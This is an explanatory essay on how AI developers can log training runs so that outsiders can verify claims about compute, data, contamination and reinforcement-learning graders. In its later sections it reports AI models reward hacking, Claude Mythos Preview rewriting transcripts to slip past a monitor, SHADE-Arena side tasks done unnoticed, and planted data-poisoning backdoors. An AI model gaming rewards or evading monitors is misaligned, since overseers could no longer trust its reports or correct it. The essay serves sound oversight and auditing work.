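Compute claims need some arithmetic. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs about twice as much. That makes two operations plus four, or six in all.

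For Marin 32B, N is about 32 billion. The configuration entries give D, since each sequence had 4,096 tokens and the log would show when the batch size changed:

| Steps | Sequences in a batch | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18,499 | 8,192 | 0.621 trillion |
| 18,500 to 21,009 | 7,680 | 0.079 trillion |
| 21,010 to 191,999 | 8,192 | 5.737 trillion |
| Total | | 6.437 trillion |

The estimate is therefore 6 × 32 billion × 6.437 trillion, or about 1.24 × 10²⁴ operations. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention layers. Fan and colleagues' version of the formula includes these operations, which add about 4% for a model with Marin's dimensions. Marin's abandoned cooldown used another 0.21 × 10²⁴ operations.

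The log must also record how many weights the model uses for each token. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token, so a verifier who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate its compute elevenfold.

This calculation gives the compute that the logged steps required, but it can't rule out other work on the same chips. Chip-hours are only a rough guide to whether there was any. The recipes that Fan and colleagues measured used between 3% and 46% of the chips' peak speed, so if the logged steps account for only a small share of that peak, the cause may be hidden work or an inefficient program.

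### Did the recorded code actually run?

None of these records proves that the logged code is the code that ran. The developer controls both the training program and the program that writes the entries, and could log the digest of an approved container while starting a different one. The configuration, commit and container entries would then be the same as if the approved container had run.

One reply is that hardware can measure the code as the machine loads it, so a dishonest developer can't simply type in the approved digest. *Atlas*, the Intel system described earlier, works this way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes chips that produce a signed measurement, in effect a hash, of the software present at launch.

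Training programs also load code after launch, including scripts and newly compiled kernels. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scheme that covers this code, in which keys built into the processor and the GPU sign both a record of the initial software and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. In *EnclaveX* (2026), measuring the application as well as the machine added about 1% to attestation time, though the test used a minimal application.

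Scale has been a more serious objection. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the technique as better suited to jobs on a single GPU than to full frontier runs, because the protection did not yet extend across several GPUs. Blackwell hardware now protects the links between GPUs within one system, which weakens the objection, but a large run must connect many such systems.

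Even a perfect measurement only identifies the code. A verifier still has to link the measured hash to readable source code, ideally by rebuilding the container from the logged commit and getting the same digest. The source may also contain mistakes. Fan and colleagues tried 14 cases of faulty training code. Their checks caught the five that sharply raised the loss at the first step but missed the other nine, including some that skipped part of the gradient exchange between chips. A hardware measurement would have confirmed that the faulty code was running, but not that it was wrong. Marin's lapse would also have passed a measurement of code alone, because the right program was running with one wrong setting, so the hardware has to measure the resolved configuration too.

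A platform can avoid part of the problem by not letting developers run their own code. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that accepts data, a model and settings, and trains only with workflows that the platform's operators have approved. Users cannot falsify the record by running their own script. But the prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, and its designers accept that users have less freedom. A run like Marin's, which introduced a new clipping method at step 72,233 and a new architecture at step 80,000, would have had to wait for approval of each change.

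A verifier can also test what the code did. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record short fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and data around each update, then replay a random sample of updates to check whether the declared procedure gives the same result. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies a similar idea to clipping in privacy-preserving training. The GPUs do most of the computation, and a small trusted program recomputes a sample of it.

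Replay could have caught Marin's lapse even if the log had wrongly listed clipping as on, but only at steps where clipping would have changed the update. If there were 150 such steps, replaying a random 1% of all steps would have had about a 78% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. An accurate configuration entry would have shown the lapse with certainty and almost no effort, so replay is mainly worth doing when the verifier doubts the developer's honesty.

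Liu and Sharma's system made training a model with 2 billion weights take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. Their fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the records. They assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption when the developer has full control of the training job and plenty of time.

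## What must be recorded about the training data?

The resolved configuration lists the datasets a run should read, but only by name. If someone replaces the files behind `dolmino/wiki`, one of Marin's dataset names, the configuration hash stays the same. The log therefore needs hashes of the data itself, which developers can list in a shard manifest.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* already provides a format for recording training data. It adapts a standard for tracing the origin of photos and videos, and its dataset manifests list an address and a hash for each file. A verifier can use this list to detect a swapped file, but needs finer detail to check a claim about a single document.

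### Building a manifest

The developer builds the manifest after all filtering and cleaning, from the files that the loader will read:

1. A program hashes each document together with a short description of it. The result is a leaf.
2. The program combines the leaves into a Merkle tree and computes its root.
3. The developer signs the root and the number of leaves, and adds both to the log before the run reads the first document.

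Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a leaf that covers a training example, the desired answer, the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing code. Pre-training data has no separate answer, so its leaf could be a hash of these fields (the values are invented):

```
text             sha256:4c1e...a8
source           web address and download date
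licence          CC BY 4.0
preprocessing    sha256:d90b...33 (script that produced this version)
generator        none, or the model that wrote the text
```

Because the leaf includes the description, the root changes if a developer later relabels a scraped page as licensed. The root can't show whether the original label was correct.

The simple tree in the first section's diagram lacks one safeguard. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the specification for public certificate logs, puts a byte with the value 0 in front of every leaf and a byte with the value 1 in front of every pair before hashing them. Without these bytes, a developer could present the 64 bytes of h1 + h2 as a document and "prove" that it is in the list, because its hash would be h12.

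Each leaf of the Merkle tree can represent a shard or a single document. Suppose a dataset has 15 billion documents, split into a million shards of 15,000 each. With one leaf per shard, an inclusion proof needs only 20 hashes. But to show a publisher that one article is in the data, the developer has to hand over the whole shard, including 14,999 other documents that the publisher doesn't need to see.

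With one leaf per document, the proof is longer but reveals only that document. A tree with 33 levels of pairs holds up to 8.6 billion leaves and one with 34 holds up to 17.2 billion, so the proof needs up to 34 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up at most 1,088 bytes.

To check the proof, the verifier combines the leaf with the supplied hashes one at a time, as in the first section's example. The document's position in the list, counted from zero, determines the order. If the position is odd, the supplied hash goes on the left, and if it is even, on the right. The verifier then halves the position, rounding down, and repeats. Shard C in the diagram has position 2, so h4 goes on the right. Half of 2 is 1, so h12 goes on the left. (A tree that isn't full needs one extra rule at its right-hand edge.)

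A developer can have both kinds of leaf by building a small tree inside each shard and using its root as the shard's leaf in the main tree. It takes 14 hashes to get from a document to its shard's root and 20 more to get from there to the dataset's root, again 34 in total. The loader can then check whole shards and a publisher can check a single article, but the developer has to store far more hashes.

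Recording a single root at the start of a run is rarely enough. The last phase of Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, for example, used datasets released since the team's previous cooldown attempt. Each new dataset needs its own manifest entry before the loader first reads from it.

### From the data available to the data read

A Merkle root fixes a list of documents, but it doesn't prove that the developer trained on them. The developer could commit to 15 billion documents and train on half of them, or on different data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) overstates what a root does by describing it as binding the trainer to the exact dataset used, though the paper acknowledges that its records don't prove that the training computation was correct.

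The test from the first section, which looks for two histories that would leave the same log, gives four further records:

| Record | Histories it tells apart |
|---|---|
| Mixture weights | The run read a dataset once, or ten times |
| Shuffle method and seed | Each batch mixed many topics, or came from one corner of the data |
| Loader position at each restart | The run repeated a batch, skipped it, or read it once |
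| Hash of each batch read | The loader followed the schedule, or read other data |

Mixture weights can differ a lot from the sizes of the datasets. In its first cooldown, Marin took 70% of the tokens from its main web collection and 30% from other sources, which it weighted roughly by size. But it gave FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, ten times its natural share. An inclusion proof for a FLAN document would look the same with or without this extra weight.

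A verifier can work out the intended contents of every batch from the weights, the shuffle method and the seed. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by outside providers, relies on this. Its task description includes the dataset's root, the training rules and the settings needed for a replay, so both the provider and a committee of checkers can reconstruct the batch schedule before training starts.

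The schedule also depends on the loader's position after each restart. A verifier can't always calculate this by multiplying the step number by the batch size. At Marin's step 100,000, using the usual batch of 8,192 sequences would overstate the position by about 1.3 million sequences, because the team had used smaller batches for 2,510 steps. After a rollback, the loader may read the same batches again or skip them. Without these positions, a verifier can't check Microsoft AI's claim that nobody skipped a batch in pre-training.

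All of this describes what the run should have read. To record what it actually read, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a hash tree that includes the index numbers of the documents used at each step. Index numbers show which documents the program requested, but the storage system may have returned something else. A hash of the batch itself is better evidence, and Liu and Sharma record one for every update.

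An entry for 100 steps of Marin's first cooldown could look like this, again with invented values:

```
launch           marin-32b-031
steps            160,000 to 160,099
manifests        sha256:77ab...0c (roots of 19 datasets)
mixture          sha256:e512...9f
shuffle          linear, seed 14
positions        sha256:08cd...71 (one per dataset, at step 160,000)
batches read     sha256:b3f7...2e (Merkle root of 100 batch hashes)
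```

A verifier with access to the shards can use the first six lines to rebuild any of the 100 batches, hash it and compare the result with the last line. A match shows that the program that wrote the entry had access to the scheduled data. A program could still be written to hash one batch and train on another, and a verifier would have to retrain a segment of the run to detect this.

### The test questions in Marin's cache

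An honest team can also train on the wrong data. Part of the mix for Marin's first cooldown came from Dolmino, a collection that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its OLMo models. Dolmino's maths bundle contained a file called `test.json` with questions from the GSM8K test set. Marin's corrected script left this file out, but the cooldown read the copy cached before the correction. The maths bundle made up about 1% of the mix, or roughly 12 billion tokens, and the test questions were a small part of the bundle.

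The model scored 54.7% on GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, even though it had trained on the test questions, which should have raised its score. GSM8K's original solutions contain calculator marks such as `<<16-7=9>>`, and the standard test prompt includes them, but Dolmino's versions leave them out. The team concluded that the model had learned the questions in the unmarked form and assigned very low probability to the marked form. When the team used prompts in Dolmino's style, the score looked much more reasonable.

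Contamination may not explain the whole gap. The model also did badly on MATH, a benchmark the team had no reason to think was contaminated. In the second cooldown, which used different maths data and no test questions, the GSM8K score rose to 69.1% and the MATH score rose from 10.4% to 15.3%.

The investigation started because the score was strangely low. If the score had risen by three points instead, it might have looked like progress. The configuration and the latest commit both looked correct, and only a hash of the bytes the loader read could have revealed that it was reading an old copy of the data.

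Even that hash must be compared with a manifest from a fresh run of the corrected script. If the team had built its manifest from the cached files, the loader's hashes would have matched it even though the files contained the test questions. Alternatively, each leaf can hold a digest of the script that produced it, as in Akgül and colleagues' design. The cached leaves would then contain the old script's digest, while the log would list the new one's. This takes less computation because nobody has to process the data again.

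Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built a check of this kind for a program that identifies vehicles by their sound. Before loading any data, the program recomputes the Merkle root and stops if it differs from the signed one. Monitoring the model's accuracy would have been a poor substitute, because relabelling 48 of about 9,600 recordings from truck to car made the model mistake 96% of trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. In a run that lasts months, files can change after the initial check, so the loader should also hash each shard or batch as it reads it.

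### The faulty shuffle

The same cooldown had a second fault, which no list of documents could have shown. Near step 190,000, the training loss jumped to a different level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. Marin's team would normally expect this pattern after a change in the data mix, but nobody had changed it.

The team suspected the shuffle. Its loader chose the order of the data with the formula

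p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items, x counts the reads, and p(x) is the item to read. "Mod N" means the remainder after division by N. As long as a and N have no common factor, the loader reads every item exactly once. The formula is also cheap, because the program can compute any position without storing a long table.

The quality of the shuffle depends on a. With N = 1,000, b = 0 and a = 387, the loader reads items 0, 387, 774, 161 and so on, jumping around the dataset. With a = 3 it reads 0, 3, 6 and 9, so the first 100 reads all come from the first 300 items. If neighbouring items share a website or subject, the model will train on one kind of text for a long stretch and then on another.

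For the second cooldown, the team switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary form of x into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds. The jump did not come back, and the loss improved on all held-out text. This is good evidence, but the experiment was not clean because the team replaced the maths data at the same time.

Both shuffles use the same documents, so every inclusion proof would be equally valid for either. If the log recorded the shuffle method and the values of a, b and N, a verifier could recompute the order and see the long stretches of similar text. An attacker could also tamper with the order of the training data deliberately, which C2PA warns can poison a model.

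### Showing that a run did not read something

A missing inclusion proof doesn't show that data was excluded, because a developer can decline to produce one. Proving exclusion therefore requires arranging the tree differently.

The developer can sort the leaves by the hash of each document's text. Suppose four leaves begin with 12, 3f, 90 and d4 (in hexadecimal), and the hash of a newspaper's article begins with 57. If the article were in the tree, it would be between 3f and 90. The developer gives the newspaper inclusion proofs for those two leaves. Their positions show that they are adjacent, so the article cannot be between them. For 15 billion documents, the two proofs take at most about 2.2 kilobytes.

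The leaves must be sorted by a hash of the text alone, because the newspaper can't compute a hash that also covers the developer's notes on source and licence. Someone must also check that the whole tree is in order, or the developer could hide the article's leaf in the wrong place. An auditor can check this in one pass through the hashes, without seeing any text. The auditor should also confirm that the sorted tree and the manifest the loader uses cover the same documents.

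#### Completeness

The developer must also show that every batch came from documents in the tree. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is very hard to verify that a developer has reported all its training data without knowing which undisclosed items to test for. Batch hashes make this easier, because a verifier can see that a stretch of steps is missing without knowing what it contained.

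Even small gaps can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers intended to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. The model would write normally until it saw the phrase and then produce gibberish.

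The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. A log that accounted for 99.99% of Marin 32B's training tokens would leave out 644 million, or about 1,500 times as many. A single Marin batch could hold all 250 documents, but an attack confined to one batch would probably fail. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned documents when the documents were concentrated in fewer batches. They suggest that a model has to be trained on the poison over several successive updates. A few dozen missing batches spread over the run would therefore be more worrying than one.

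This result is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and the largest model tested was small by current standards. In related tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Even so, the result shows that a log cannot ignore small amounts of data.

A complete log would not have prevented the attack if the developer had scraped the poisoned pages unknowingly, because the manifest would list them like any others. Berghoff likewise notes that hash trees can show which data a developer used, but not whether it was clean. Once someone identifies a poisoned page, however, its hash shows which runs used it.

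#### Near-duplicates and paraphrases

A tree can correctly exclude an article while including a copy with a different headline, because the two have different hashes. For example, someone who searched Marin's manifest for the official GSM8K solutions would have found no match, because Dolmino's versions lacked the calculator marks.

Searching for passages rather than whole documents solves part of the problem. Liu and Sharma hash every window of L consecutive tokens in a batch. They treat tokens as numbers d₁ to d_L and compute

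H = (d₁ × a^(L−1) + d₂ × a^(L−2) + … + d_L) mod p

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. The program can get each window's hash cheaply from the one before. Take L = 3, a = 10, p = 97 and the tokens 4, 7, 2, 9. The first window gives 472 mod 97 = 84. To move along by one token, the program subtracts 4 × 100 from 84, multiplies by 10 and adds 9, which gives −3,151. That is 50 mod 97, the same as 729 mod 97.

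The sample code uses a window of 32 tokens. The public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses an item it contains, so a negative result is conclusive for the recorded batches. A search like this would probably have found Marin's test questions if Dolmino had kept their wording.

Developers who can search the data directly get similar results. To select documents that OLMo 2 had not been trained on, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the released pre-training and mid-training data for overlaps of 40 words or more with candidate documents. It discarded 156 candidates and warns that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

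Paraphrases are the hardest gap to close. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmark questions in the data of Olmo 3, whose developers had tried to remove them. They used numerical representations from a language model to compare texts by meaning, then had another model judge the closest matches for two programming benchmarks. They found a text with equivalent content for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming contests. For a benchmark task that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, *soft contamination*, a co-author's web page about the study, shows a Dolmino document with a different function that does the same job.

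It isn't obvious that a training document counts as a copy of a test question when it poses the same problem in different words, since many programmers have flattened a list without ever seeing the benchmark. But such documents can raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on a realistic mix of clean data and reworded questions, its benchmark performance rose by around 15%. In the reinforcement-learning data, they also found exact copies of about half the puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, which a hash search would have caught.

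Exclusion claims should be narrow enough to check. With complete batch records and access to the data, a verifier can check the claim that no batch contained 40 consecutive words from a specified set of 10,000 articles. The broader claim that the run did not train on a newspaper's reporting is close to unprovable, because other websites will have retold the stories.

Another approach is to test the finished model for signs that it has seen a text. Such tests are useful when there is no log, but a negative result is weak evidence that the text was excluded. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) notes that failing to detect a dataset doesn't show that the model never trained on it, and proposes a separate statistical test for absence. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive result is ambiguous too,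 because the standard tests can't distinguish training on a particular record from training on similar ones. A log of batches avoids this ambiguity because it holds the hash of the exact text.

### Filtering and deduplication

Most decisions about training data come before training starts, when programs discard pages that look like spam, remove personal details and drop repeated documents. A manifest of the finished dataset doesn't show what these programs did. The log should have a separate entry for each program, with the root of the input data, the digest of the code, the settings, and the root of the output data. A verifier with access to the input can then rerun a program and compare its output root with the logged one.

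If a model helped with the filtering, as the Qwen models did for Microsoft AI, the entry also needs that model's hash, because a different model would have selected different pages. The same applies to any word list or threshold that a filter uses.

Committing to a list of what each filter removed is also useful. A website that had asked a developer to leave out its pages could then get an inclusion proof for the removal list, which is better than a promise. But the proof has to give the reason for removal. If a deduplication program dropped a page because it already had a near-identical copy, and not because the owner asked, the run may well have trained on the copy. A developer who offered that removal as evidence of exclusion would be misleading the owner.

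### Machine-written data

The log needs to identify the model that wrote any synthetic text, which matters more as such text becomes common. Two datasets in Marin 32B's mix, `hq_synth` and `low_synth`, have names that mark them as synthetic but don't identify the model that wrote them. According to the shares Marin published, they supplied 30% of the tokens in pre-training and 21% in the second cooldown. Together, that is about 1.86 trillion tokens, or 29% of the tokens the released model was trained on.

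Microsoft AI's no-distillation claim depends on this information, which the "source" field in a leaf won't provide. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, the questions came from public benchmarks or were reworded versions of them, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. A leaf that listed only the benchmark as its source would be accurate but would omit the teacher model. The generator field has to cover every part of the example that a model wrote or rewrote.

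If the developer itself ran the generating model, the log can hold the hash of the model's weights, the prompt template, the sampling settings and the root of any documents the model rewrote. If the text came from another company's service, the developer can't hash the weights, but it can record the model's name and version, the date and the account used. The company could later compare these details with its own records.

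California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Shen and colleagues read the law as requiring these summaries to describe whether and how the developer used synthetic data, and how that data was generated. But a public summary can be general, and nobody can confirm it by examining the finished model. An auditor could check the summary against log entries about the generator if they were written when the text was produced.

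Developers often won't know which model, if any, generated the data they buy from vendors or download from the web. The generator field should then read "unknown" rather than "none". A developer with many unknown entries could still claim that it never set out to imitate another company's model, but it couldn't claim that its data contained no text generated by one.

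## What must be recorded when a model is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model under training writes most of the training text during the run. The developer therefore knows which model wrote that text, which may not be true of text bought from a vendor. But the text doesn't exist when the run begins, so the developer can't list it in a manifest and sign the root in advance. The developer can commit to the tasks beforehand, but what the model learns also depends on what it wrote and how a grader scored it.

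### From one attempt to an update

Reinforcement learning takes place in environments. An environment is a package of code that contains a task, the tools the model may use (a web browser, say, or a spreadsheet) and a way to score the result. One attempt at a task is an episode, or trajectory, and goes roughly like this:

1. The environment's code sends the model a prompt.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, also called its chain of thought, uses the tools and gives an answer.
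3. The code assembles a text for the grader, which normally includes the task and the answer.
4. The grader returns a score, which becomes the reward.
5. The training program compares this reward with the average for other attempts at the same task. It makes the text of above-average attempts more likely in future and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

In the simplest version of the last step, the program moves the weights in the direction

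(r − b) × ∇ log π(y)

where r is the reward, b the average reward, y the text the model wrote, π(y) the probability the model gave to that text, and ∇ the gradient. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, then b is 0.5. The two successful attempts get a push of +0.5 and the two failures a push of −0.5.

### Records in place of a manifest

Six kinds of record do the work that the manifest did for pre-training:

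| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Versions of the environment and its tools | Whether the model could search the web, or whether its tests had a loophole |
| Full prompt | What instructions the model had, and which shortcuts they allowed |
| Sampled output | Which text the training program reinforced or discouraged |
| Version of the grader and its instructions | Who made the grader, and what its instructions rewarded |
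| Exact text the grader received | What the grader could base its score on |
| Reward | How strongly the program pushed, and in which direction |

The log must include the full prompt because the same act can be cheating under one prompt and allowed under another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits a certain shortcut so that a model that learns it doesn't also learn to break rules in general. Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly. The monitor did not flag one hack because the prompt had permitted it.

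The output record should mark any text that the model didn't write. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic added environments that penalise behaviour such as a model giving itself extra access rights. In some variants, the misbehaviour is already written into the episode, and the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. Without a mark, an investigator could easily attribute that misbehaviour to the model.

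A record of one episode could look like this (all values invented):

```
launch           rl-office-009
step             4,120
episode          387
model            sha256:6d2f...b1 (weights that wrote the output)
environment      sha256:a90c...4e (office tasks, version 31)
tools            spreadsheet 2.4, file browser 1.9
prompt           sha256:18e7...d0
output           sha256:c35b...77 (reasoning, tool calls, answer)
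prefilled        none
grader           sha256:f102...9a
instructions     sha256:7be4...03
grader input     sha256:2c68...e5
reward           0.73
```

The log can hold a single Merkle root for all the episodes in a step, with their texts kept in the retained material. A verifier could in principle regenerate the outputs from the weights, the prompts and the random seeds, but tool use can prevent this because, for example, a web search won't return the same pages next year.

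These records would help a verifier check several claims. Microsoft AI's no-distillation claim, read strictly, depends on who made the graders. Anthropic states that it doesn't train directly against the monitors it uses to look for misbehaviour, which a verifier could check by comparing the list of graders with the list of monitors. The claim that no grader scored the model's written reasoning is harder to check.

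### Did any reward depend on the reasoning?

A December revision of Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) added that the company had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought.

Developers care about this because a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a test done while the company was training what was then its most advanced model. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, read that model's reasoning and looked for reward hacks in coding tasks. It did much better than a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs.

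Reinforcement learning always trains the reasoning in a loose sense, because y in the formula includes it. The claim is about what r depends on. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task twice in the same way, and admits it in its reasoning only the first time. A grader that sees only the code misses the cheating and gives both attempts 1. The average is 1, so r − b is zero for both, and neither attempt contributes to the update. A grader that also reads the reasoning gives the first attempt 0 and the second 1. The average drops to 0.5, and the update makes the attempt with the admission less likely and the one without it more likely.

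A verifier can check whether a grader saw only the work it was meant to score by reading the text the grader received. Suppose a model is trained on office tasks, and the grader is instructed to score the finished spreadsheet. The environment's code might send the grader only the spreadsheet, or a bug might make it send the whole transcript. The prompts and instructions would be identical in both cases, and the rewards would look plausible either way. The code would differ, but a verifier relying on it would have to spot a bug that the programmers missed.

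A program that has both the output and the grader's input can search for long passages that appear in both, much as it would search training data for a newspaper article. It would raise some false alarms, because models often repeat some of their reasoning in the answer, and it would miss paraphrases.

### Accidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

According to Anthropic, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred in environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

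*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, lists two other incidents. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the reasoning at all.

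Redwood Research also applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding accidental grading of its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI later disclosed that it had built a program to detect graders with access to the reasoning and had found several in past training runs. One of these graders had scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines that disclosure.

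Google's case became public in October, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a penalty for taking shortcuts, which the company had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. To estimate how training on the reasoning affects a model, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model, according to a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

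Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for loopholes and for mismatches between prompts and rewards. It fixed numerous faults but missed some. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them, though it calls this wild speculation. It estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check should have taken a couple of weeks.

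The wording of the claim also matters. Anthropic reports a second exception to its rule, unrelated to rewards. Before fine-tuning the model on transcripts from earlier models, it ran some of the transcripts through filters that could read the reasoning. Discarding examples because of their reasoning also influences what a model learns to write. The earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research points out that Claude models sometimes reason in the answer, where any grader will read it.

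Grader records let a developer safely claim only that no reward in this run depended on text in the reasoning field. To support a broader claim, the log must also record what each filter read and which model wrote each transcript, with a link to that model's log.

### Searching runs that have already finished

OpenAI could apply its detector to past runs only because enough of their records had survived. If the company had kept just the rewards and the final weights, the detector would have had no data to analyse. Google also took its figures from an existing run, and it needed outputs from the start and end of that run to compare the model's behaviour at those two points.

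The developers in these cases didn't know during training that they would need to ask this question about these graders. A log field for the answer would not have helped. For the faulty episodes of Mythos Preview, an engineer would have entered "reasoning visible to grader: no" in good faith, which would have been false. The text that the grader received doesn't depend on what anyone believed at the time, and developers can use it to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet.

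A developer can keep each output and the exact version of each environment, and avoid separately storing the grader's input, which repeats much of the output. To check an old episode, an engineer runs the old scoring code on the old output and inspects the input that the code assembles for the grader. This works if the code still runs and the fault was in the code. It would not reveal a fault in a separate grading service that the company has since replaced.

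Old outputs are also worth keeping because a later monitor might catch reward hacks that the current one misses. In a test on realistic reward hacks, Anthropic found that its monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts of detectable hacks to make them harder to spot. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the rewriting test unrealistically harsh, since it doesn't train against the monitor. Still, some hacks got past the monitor without any disguise, including one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

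### How many grader inputs must an auditor read?

An auditor without a detector can read a random sample of grader inputs. If a share p of all inputs contains reasoning, the chance that n random inputs all look clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At the 8% of Mythos Preview, 100 samples would miss the fault with probability 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

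which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Incident | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, one grader | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate error | 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

The share in the last row is an upper limit, so the number of samples needed would be higher. Redwood Research proposed auditing 100 samples and thought this would probably have caught the 8% error if the auditor knew to look for exposed reasoning. An auditor who recognised it only half the time would still have had about a 98% chance of noticing the error.

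If an auditor samples 100 inputs and finds no fault, they can say with 95% confidence only that the fault affects less than about 3% of episodes. To verify the claim that it affects none, they would have to check the whole run.

Choosing where to sample can reduce the work. If a run of 10 million episodes has 1,000 faulty ones, all in the last 100,000, they make up 0.01% of the run but 1% of the final stretch. A 95% chance of finding at least one then takes about 30,000 random samples from the whole run, but only 299 from the final stretch. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the auditing on especially influential parts of training, and the end may be one of them, because few updates follow that could undo the effect. But an auditor who samples only the final stretch will miss a fault in the middle, and sampling every stretch of that length as densely would again take about 30,000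 samples.

For faults like Anthropic's, it is better to save at least one full grader input for every version of every environment, because such faults come from code and tend to affect all the episodes that use it. A run with 2,000 environment versions would need 2,000 saved inputs, and an environment that supplied one episode in 100,000 would be covered as well as one that supplied a tenth of the run. A new input should also be saved whenever the grader, or the code that connects it to the environment, changes.

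This method fails if the fault appears only under certain conditions. For example, a program might send the grader the whole transcript only when it can't find where the answer begins. Saving the longest input and a few random ones for each version would help. The developer should not control the random selection, since a dishonest developer would choose clean examples. The developer could first commit to the hashes of all the inputs, and a random number from outside the company could then determine which ones the developer must keep.

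Redwood Research also proposes taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning, and running the reward function again. If the reward changes by more than it does between identical repeats, it depends on the reasoning. This would catch a leak that a text search can't, such as a penalty based on the length of the reasoning. It requires a working copy of the grader and the environment, so a hash of each is not enough.

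### Did the exposure change the models?

Complete records could show that graders received the reasoning in 8% of episodes without showing whether this made any difference, because a grader's score may not depend on all the text it receives.

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. The error alone doesn't explain the rise well, because Opus 4.6 had the same error and Mythos Preview is far more capable in general.

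To look for an effect, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also scored how well a monitor could predict behaviour from the reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, it repeated the training and again saw no effect on the score.

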